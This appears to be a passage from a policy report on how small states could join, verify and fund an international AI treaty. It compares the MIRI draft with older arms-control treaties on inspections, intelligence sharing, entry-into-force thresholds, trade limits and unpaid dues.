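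Suppose the two analysts each earn $40,000 a year, the salary assumed earlier for a small state's officials, and check ten sites four times a year. At the prices given earlier, the images would cost $15,000 to $300,000 a year, bringing the total to between $95,000 and $380,000. Ten neighbouring states could share this for $9,500 to $38,000 each. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites also provide free images in which each pixel covers ten metres. These are too coarse for counting cooling units but detailed enough to show that a large building has appeared.

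Governments can restrict access to the satellite images that their companies sell, including the sharpest ones. In 2001 the United States bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the war there. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing, then restored that access within about a week. A small member should therefore have contracts with suppliers in at least two countries that are unlikely to cut off access together. Its licences should also allow it to share the images it buys, which ordinary licences often forbid.

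### What the MIRI draft would send a small member

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would collect members' declarations, inspection results and intelligence. It would have to pass all of this, unfiltered, to the United States and China. No other member would have a similar right. The Executive Council could invite members of its choice to its discussions and give them sensitive information for that purpose. The technical body would also serve as a central point for "sharing information", but the draft has no rule on who receives what.

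A small member could raise a concern about another member, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. States outside the agreement would have no duty to respond. A small member could also request a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so either the United States or China could block it.

Older treaties make such inspections harder to block. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection that the inspected state cannot refuse. Under the test-ban treaty, all members would elect a 51-member council from different regions, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026).

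| Treaty | What it takes for a requested inspection to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nothing more, unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours |
| Test-ban treaty, once in force | 30 votes on a council of 51 |
| MIRI draft | Agreement of both the United States and China |

No state has ever used the chemical rule, though it looks generous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have not demanded challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful friend. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would probably help a small state more than a right it was afraid to use.

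None of these rules would open sites in non-member countries to inspection. Suppose a small member photographs a suspicious building in a neighbouring non-member. Under the draft, it could send the pictures to the technical body, which would pass them to Washington and Beijing. The Council could ask the neighbour for information, but the neighbour would not have to reply. The small member would have no right to learn what either power already knew about the building, or even what the Council had decided.

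The draft has one advantage here because the United States and China distrust each other and would each run their own verification. If both said that a non-party was training a banned model, a small state could trust that more than a claim from one of them. It would have less protection if the two powers shared an interest in the accusation, or if one kept quiet about a friend in return for the other's silence.

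The rule that gives two intelligence services everything inspectors see could also put off non-parties that might otherwise cooperate. A country with one foreign-owned data centre might let neutral inspectors in to keep its supply of chips, but it would be less willing if they shared what they saw with those services. Blix's one-way rule was meant to prevent such sharing.

### Who does the inspecting in older treaties

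The draft gives American and Chinese officials much of the work that other multilateral treaties often give to an international staff. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements that shows how common each arrangement has been. An analysis of all 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

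Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspections or remote monitoring, from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They sorted inspectors into three types: those one party sends to another, those who work for a body the treaty creates, and those the treaty borrows from an existing organisation. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties.

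These percentages appear to be shares of mechanisms, not treaties. No whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer gives 4.9%, but 3 out of 61 mechanisms does. Likewise, 18 out of 38 gives 47.4%, and 61 and 38 add up to the 99 mechanisms in the sample. The original post does not include these counts or explain how borderline cases were decided. Mechanisms from the same treaty are also likely to resemble each other, so the sample provides less evidence than 99 independent cases would.

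Even so, a tenfold difference is unlikely to be an accident of coding. Using the same database, another team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) also found in *Who Watches?* that whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral best predicted the type of inspection. This is probably because two states can inspect each other directly, but 150 states would form 11,175 pairs, and most of those states have no inspectors to send.

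The figures support international inspectors less than they seem to, because more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use them. Members of the multilateral Open Skies treaty, for example, did their own observing. The percentages also reflect what negotiators chose and do not measure how well it worked. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored 31 treaties from the database on the strength of their verification, counting inspectors' independence toward the score. That is a reasonable way to rank treaties, but it cannot test whether independence is valuable, because it assumes that it is.

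Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with other states' satellites and similar systems, all in bilateral treaties. They probably missed some, because Scher and colleagues cite similar wording in the multilateral test-ban treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues also has such a clause, which protects the satellites of states that have them but gives other states no right to the pictures.

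For a small member, the most useful finding may be that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. A common body can own cameras and sensors and send the results to everyone, whereas a government that sends its own inspectors usually holds the records.

An international staff for AI would be expensive to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The United States and China might find it easier to borrow such people from their own companies, which is a practical argument for the draft's approach. But then the only people able to interpret the evidence would work for the two governments.

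### Whether sharing would expose sources

Intelligence agencies would object that if 150 governments see the evidence, the non-party will soon see it too, and could then find the informant, change its codes or move its chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues more generally that each extra measure of assurance may reveal something of strategic value. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections gave assurance but also opportunities to spy. The treaty both countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

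The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that have access. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with two governments and about 78% with 150. No agency would share an informant's report at that risk, and it would be right to refuse, because a leak could get the informant killed.

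But the draft does not avoid this problem. The United States and China would each see anything the other gave the technical body, so neither would hand over material it wanted to hide from the other. A Dutch or Japanese agency would hesitate for the same reason. The technical body would therefore tend to receive information that its suppliers were willing to let a rival see. Much of it would also be fairly safe to share with small members, except for material that both powers wanted to keep from a particular non-party.

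Most of the evidence in the worked budget is not very secret. Export totals, bought images and public company records do not come from informants, and Epoch AI's method for estimating a site's size is already public. A non-party that learned which sites members were watching might disguise its next one, but it would have to assume they were already watching its largest sites. Members' own chip registers are more sensitive because they could help a thief or a saboteur, but small members do not need them to judge an accusation against an outsider.

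The treaty could give all members the images, export totals and coordinates behind each finding about a non-party, and state how confident the technical body is. Secret intelligence would need a smaller audience, so members outside the Council could elect six analysts to examine it in a secure room and report whether they agreed with the conclusion, much as the IAEA's Board looked at the photographs of North Korea. With eight groups of readers instead of two, the chance of a leak in the example would rise from 2% to about 8%. At the prices used earlier, the six posts would cost between $2.1 million and $2.7 million a year, less than 1% of the assumed $286 million budget.

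The two powers might still refuse to show the analysts their best material. The analysts could then report that they had not seen enough to agree with the accusation, and a small member would know to treat it as cautiously as Powell's photographs deserved.

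## Setting terms of entry and dealing with members that do not pay

A small state that can afford the dues and check the evidence may still see nothing to gain by joining. A treaty's drafters can offer it money, help or computing power, put it at a greater disadvantage if it stays out, or promise not to bind it until enough others have joined.

| Clause | Hesitation it addresses | How it can fail |
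|---|---|---|
| Founders pay for the early monitoring | Joining while few states share the bill | Founders stop paying, or expect control in return |
| Capped or deferred dues | An open-ended bill | Deferral saves little if the dues are already small |
| Paid help with laws and reporting | Too few lawyers and officials | The work stops when the grant does |
| Access to members' computing power | No visible benefit | Nobody in the country can use it, or non-parties can rent the same chips |
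| Trade limits on non-parties | Staying out is free | Another supplier takes the business |
| Entry into force at a threshold | Being bound while others are not | One large state holds up the treaty |
| Regional groups that join and report together | Retaliation, or too few staff | The group waits for its slowest member |

### Dues, deadlines and paid help

Capping a small state's dues saves it far more than delaying them. In the earlier example with high prices, a founder paying an equal share would owe about $127 million over its first ten years. A state with a $10 billion economy and a share capped at 0.01% would never owe more than $57,000 a year. Waiving its first three annual bills would therefore save it $170,000 at most. If the founders paid for everything, later members would save only a little more.

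Paid help is worth more partly because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets tight deadlines. Each member has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its chip clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and register them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any AI chips move. A state without such clusters would presumably still have to confirm that it has none and submit an empty form four times a year. Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) do not submit even one declaration a year. The treaty could let states without clusters report annually, and start their 120 days only once the coalition has paid for an official to do the work.

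### What brought countries into the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for combining a penalty with an offer. In 1990 its members stopped importing ozone-damaging chemicals from countries outside the protocol. In 1993 they also stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and banned imports of their refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing them. A non-member could avoid the ban if it reported its data and the members agreed that it was obeying the protocol's limits.

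The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, because rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing a project without the banned chemicals. A refrigerator factory, for example, could claim the cost of converting its production line but not its running costs. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money.

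The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gave much of the credit to the protocol's ban on trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members. Without it, factories could have moved to countries outside the protocol and sold their products back to members. The threat was believable because carrying it out protected members' own producers. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) also found that trade measures drew countries in, including South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods.

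The order of events suggests that the fund mattered more for China and India. But the discovery of the ozone hole had alarmed governments everywhere, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes, so nobody can say how many countries the ban or the fund would have brought in on its own.

A trade ban on AI chips would affect fewer countries. Almost every country buys refrigerators, but most non-parties would have few AI chips and might not want more. For those states, the fund is the more useful model. It helps more than 140 developing countries pay for a small government office that collects data and drafts rules. A small member of an AI agreement would need almost exactly the same support.

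The fund also offers a model for regional groups. In 2011 it approved a joint plan for 12 Pacific island states to phase out a later group of refrigerants, so each state didn't have to prepare its own. The 12 had already joined the protocol separately. States that had to join an AI agreement as a group would also need a rule allowing the others to go ahead if one parliament was slow to approve it.

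### What trade limits did for the chemical treaty

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. In April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they also stopped trading a second group of chemicals that have both industrial and weapons uses. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, an exporter only needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the buyer will use them.

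The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members worried countries that exported chemicals. American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty and warned that staying out could cost them $600 million a year in sales. The US Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

There is less evidence that the limits persuaded small states to join. The convention had 87 members when it came into force and about 130 by the end of 1999. Roughly a dozen states joined in 2000, when the second ban began, but fewer than ten joined over the next two years. The convention's organisation started a membership drive in late 2003, and membership reached 175 by the end of 2005. The later arrivals were mostly small or poor countries with little chemical trade. Their timing fits the peer pressure that the Cook Islands official Myra Moeka'a described in the Pacific better than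 a fear of losing imports.

### When the treaty should take effect

A government can commit early at little risk if the treaty doesn't bind it or require it to pay until enough other countries have ratified. This would remove the main reason to wait for others to join.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any countries, and took effect before Russia, which had the largest stockpile, had joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it for everyone else. Of the nine that have not ratified, the CTBTO lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States as having signed the treaty, and India,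 North Korea and Pakistan as not having signed it.

For an AI agreement, drafters could use a share of the world's AI chips. If the United States has about 75% of them, China 15% and everyone else 10%, as in the earlier illustration, the exact number matters a great deal:

- Above 25%, the treaty could not take effect without the United States.
- Above 85%, it could not take effect without China either.
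- Above 90%, it would also need other countries, and one with a large enough share could block it.

A threshold of 88% would therefore protect small states from joining an agreement that left out either power, without giving a third country a veto. A minimum of perhaps 50 states would stop the two powers from starting alone and writing the detailed rules before others joined.

The agreement may never reach its threshold for entry into force. Test-ban signatories faced this problem and built their monitoring network anyway. AI signatories could similarly fund export tracking and satellite analysis before any limits took effect. AI training would remain unrestricted, but members would already have skilled staff and a list of known sites.

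### Incentives and penalties in the MIRI proposal

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that the coalition offer members access to its computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, technical assistance and cost-sharing. The team gives no amounts for these benefits. The coalition would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, ban imports of AI services developed in them, and restrict their supplies of raw materials for AI hardware. Countries with many chips that still refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition might sabotage prohibited research.

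A ban on importing a country's AI services has no effect if the country has no AI companies. Denying it chips matters only if it has or wants a data centre, and even then its people could rent members' chips under supervision. Access to computing power is therefore a weak incentive unless members get it free, at a discount or ahead of everyone else.

The coalition could close that gap by also barring non-parties from renting members' chips or using their AI models, an option that the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mentions. Every country would then lose something by staying out. But the ban would penalize hospitals and students in countries that had never tried to build anything dangerous, and the coalition would lose the chance to see what those countries' researchers were running.

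The draft would also restrict members' access to hardware. The technical body would allow AI chip sales to members by default, but the United States and China would both have to agree to sales of the machines that make chips. A small country that hosts chips and wants to start making them would therefore need permission from both powers.

### Whether denying chips coerces small states

One objection is that a small country was free to buy these chips before the agreement and would lose that right without having done anything wrong. Calling the offer voluntary doesn't fully answer this objection if a country that refuses it would lose a whole industry.

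Supporters can reply that nobody is obliged to sell a dangerous technology to a buyer who refuses inspection. Nuclear suppliers already require inspection, and members that sold chips without it would defeat their own treaty. This argument seems right for large clusters but much less convincing for sanctions on a state whose only offence is not joining. The MIRI team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how to treat holdouts, but governments sanctioned both over their nuclear programmes, so these cases offer little guidance on how to treat a country like Belize. North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

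A less coercive approach would be to make inspection, rather than membership, the condition for buying chips. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that followed its rules worked the same way. Some states would never join, so the coalition would lose their dues and their help in preventing banned research. But it would still know how they were using their chips, which is most of what it wants from them.

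The other worry is that refused buyers will go to a rival supplier. If China stayed out of the agreement, it could supply small states without matching American output. The chips in the Chinese data centre at Horinger alone would fill the 20-megawatt site in the earlier example more than three times over. China would also gain a reason to defend its customers. If the United States and China were both members, a refused buyer could turn only to smugglers.

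A coalition without the United States or China would have to use access to its own markets as leverage. LaForge and Orr (2026) argue in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union's members could make this access conditional on safety testing and independent audits. This would put pressure on American and Chinese AI companies, which want the customers, and threaten small states much less. But a company can pass an audit in Brussels while running a banned project at home, so market access is a poor substitute for control over chips.

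### Many small debts

Member states commonly fail to pay their share, even when the sums are tiny. The United Nations reported in 2024 that some contributions to the cost of Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings had been outstanding since 1995.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, had 118 parties in March 2026 (Solmirano, *Status of Participation*, 2026). In slides with cash-flow projections for 2025, the treaty's secretariat put total unpaid contributions at $363,530. The number of states that owed money was 19, 28 or 45, depending on the budget year. States have had longer to pay off older debts, so these numbers don't necessarily mean that payment is getting worse. If 45 states owed the whole sum, they owed about $8,000 each on average.

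Small debts have little effect on the test-ban organisation's large budget. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year and 20 that had paid in part. The other 63 signatories had paid nothing. Collection fell from about 95% of dues in 2024 to 84% in 2025, leaving a gap of roughly $22 million. But at UN rates, the states that had not paid in full, excluding the United States, would together owe only about 4% of the budget. The United States had paid only in part, and its unpaid dues must account for most of the gap.

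Poverty does not fully explain who pays, since Eritrea and Haiti paid their 2025 test-ban dues in full.

Even small debts cause trouble when the budget is also small. By December 2018 the BWC was so short of money that its members set up a Working Capital Fund, a pool of voluntary contributions to cover bills until dues arrive. Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018) attributes the shortage to a few members that did not pay on time and in full. The United States refused to accept Venezuela as vice-chair of that year's meeting, partly because Venezuela had not paid, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics*.

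The UN cancelled the first formal session of talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, planned for August 2017, because several members, above all Brazil, had not paid. States that had paid had to wait until November for the talks to start.

### A large payer that stops

The United States has withheld money from the test-ban organisation before. It lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million in dues going back to 2002. The Washington Times (2007) reported that officials in Vienna feared they might be unable to finish the monitoring network and warned that other countries might stop paying too. American payments recovered under President Obama, who wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so the change of policy probably did more to restore them than the loss of the vote.

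The United States is behind again on its CTBTO dues. The CTBTO's list for 23 August 2026 shows that 95 states had paid that year's dues in full and 27 in part, while the United States had paid nothing. It may still pay for 2026, since it often pays late in the year, and China had paid only part by then. The United States has also fallen behind on the UN's main budget. A UN spokesman confirmed that Washington paid none of its UN dues in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

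A member can also withdraw deliberately without paying what it owes. In January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international organisations, China Daily (2026) reported. The United States left the World Health Organization the same month. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year. It left owing about $260 million. A clause requiring members to settle their debts before leaving is evidently hard to enforce against a large member.

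The same contrast would be much sharper in an AI agreement. With 150 members and a $286 million monitoring budget, the 97 states with the lowest UN rates could all stop paying and the budget would lose less than $1.5 million. If the United States alone stopped paying its 22% share, the budget would lose $63 million. If the other members covered that loss in proportion to their own shares, a state with a 0.01% share would pay about $37,000 a year instead of $29,000.

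The draft by Scher and colleagues is even more vulnerable to non-payment. If only the United States and China funded it and split the bill equally, either could withhold $143 million, and no other member would have to replace it. The article on funding has no rule for a Council member that fails to pay. Suspending that member's vote would leave the other power in sole control, which neither would accept. The arrangement that costs small members least would therefore let either power close the inspectorate by withholding its payment.

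### Which remedies have worked

The prospect of losing their vote persuades some states to pay, but usually only the minimum. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member can lose its General Assembly vote once its arrears reach two full years' dues. Myanmar's National Unity Government, which opposes the military regime, has made the minimum payment three times since the 2021 coup and kept the country's vote through 2026, according to BNI's *NUG-funded payments secure Myanmar's UN voting rights through 2026*. But nine countries had no vote in February 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026).

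The UN makes exceptions for states that cannot pay. The General Assembly let Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep voting in 2021 despite their arrears, while Iran and the Central African Republic were about to lose their votes, Arab News reported. Iran complained that American sanctions prevented it from transferring the money. In January 2022 South Korea used Iranian funds frozen in the country to pay about $18 million on Iran's behalf, and Iran got its vote back. An AI coalition that imposes sanctions should still give sanctioned members a way to pay their dues, or it may disqualify members that are trying to pay.

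Suspending members' votes can also distort elections. In October 2020, while the test-ban organisation's members were arguing over who would lead it next, they had to decide whether states in arrears could vote. They restored voting rights to only a few, according to PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020). In an AI coalition, a large member could pay poor members' arrears just before a close vote. Setting a payment deadline several months before the vote would make this harder.

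Payment plans have a mixed record. Georgia, Moldova, Niger and Tajikistan used them to clear old UN debts. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) adopted guidelines for payment plans, but the ATT Secretariat recorded no formal request for one. The WHO FCTC Secretariat, which serves the tobacco control treaty, found that reminders led some members to clear their arrears, but no member submitted a plan. A plan seems to help a government that has already decided to pay and owes more than it can find in one year, but it is of little use to a government that has lost a $2,000 invoice.

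Charging interest hasn't solved the problem either. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges interest on overdue contributions at 3% a year from the fourth month of the financial year and 6% from the seventh. By the end of 2025 it had calculated 2.3 million Swiss francs of such interest. A rich member can ignore interest at these rates, but it adds to the debt that a poor member is already struggling to pay.

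Reserve funds can cover late payments if they are large enough. The Arms Trade Treaty's reserve relies on donations, and Germany's contribution of €50,000 in 2022 would cover less than a sixth of the arrears. The test-ban organisation, by contrast, had a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. Its members agreed to let it keep $12.4 million of that instead of taking it back, which helped it hold its 2026 budget at its 2025 level.

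An AI coalition could build a $63 million reserve, enough to replace a year of American dues. A state with a 0.01% share would make a one-time payment of $6,300 towards it. But the reserve could not indefinitely replace the dues of a member that left permanently, so the treaty also needs a rule for raising the other members' shares after the first year.

Payment in advance protects an organisation from running up debts, but one late payment can force a meeting to be cancelled, as happened to the talks on autonomous weapons. It works better when small members use it for convenience. A state that owes $28,600 a year could pay $143,000 for five years at once, so its finance ministry would approve one transfer instead of five. For large payers, the proposed charge on chip sales would have a similar effect because the money would arrive before the inspectors had to do the work. But the charge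 would need a national law, which a hostile legislature could repeal.

### Terms for a state with a $10 billion economy

The small state from the earlier example earns $6 million a year from its foreign-owned data centre. Joining would cost it $200,000 a year for five officials and at most $57,000 in dues. Suppose the chance that the owner leaves as soon as the state joins is 30%. Over ten years, the state can then expect:

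- $60 million if no agreement ever exists
- $30 million if it stays out and cannot replace its chips after five years
- $39.4 million if it joins with UN-type dues and no other help

The table gives the state's cost and benefit under each clause. For the computing grant, it assumes members give the state free time on 100 H100-equivalents, worth $2 an hour each, and local researchers manage to use half of it.

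| Clause | Cost to the state over ten years | Benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Founders carry the first three years, then dues capped at 0.01% | $0.4 million | Saves $0.2 million, or over $120 million compared with equal shares as a founder |
| Coalition pays the five officials | None | $2.0 million |
| Or a regional office does part of the work, so the state pays for three posts | $1.2 million | Saves $0.8 million |
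| Free computing time | Staff who can use it | $8.8 million |
| No chips for non-parties | $30 million if it stays out | None |
| Entry into force only with both the United States and China | A possible delay | Avoids a loss of up to $20.6 million |
| Owner promises to stay for ten years | Perhaps a tax concession | $18.0 million |

The entry-into-force clause is worth so much because joining too early is risky. If non-parties could still buy chips, the state would expect $39.4 million if it joined, compared with $60 million if it stayed out.

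The waiver, the paid officials, the computing time and the owner's promise would together raise the value of joining to $68.4 million. That is more than the state would have earned without any agreement, which largely answers the complaint about coercion. Without the owner's promise, joining would be worth $50.4 million, which is still better than staying out, but only because the coalition had made staying out worse.

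The coalition could afford a small computing grant. Giving 100 H100-equivalents to each of 80 poor members would take 8,000 chips, or 0.04% of the 20 million that members hold in the earlier example. But renting those chips would cost $140 million a year, nearly half the monitoring budget, so their owners would want to know who would pay for them.

To get the owner's promise, the state will have to consider what happens if it leaves the agreement. According to the MIRI team, a withdrawing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters. At 2025 prices, the chips in this data centre are worth $300 million to $750 million. A company is unlikely to leave them in a country whose next government might withdraw, unless the treaty lets the company move them to another member before the withdrawal.

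The state also has more to fear from a large member's unpaid dues than from its own. Under the draft, if the technical body decides that it cannot verify what a site's chips are doing, the chips must be switched off. An inspectorate that had lost half its income might have to make that decision about many sites. Each month of closure would cost this state $500,000, nearly nine years of dues. The state could ask for a fallback, though it cannot reasonably ask to run the chips without any checks. Scher and colleagues note that chips connected by slow cables can still run existing models but effectively cannot train new ones. Inspectors could fit and seal such cables and leave cameras behind, so that the data centre could keep serving customers until the coalition could pay for inspectors to return.
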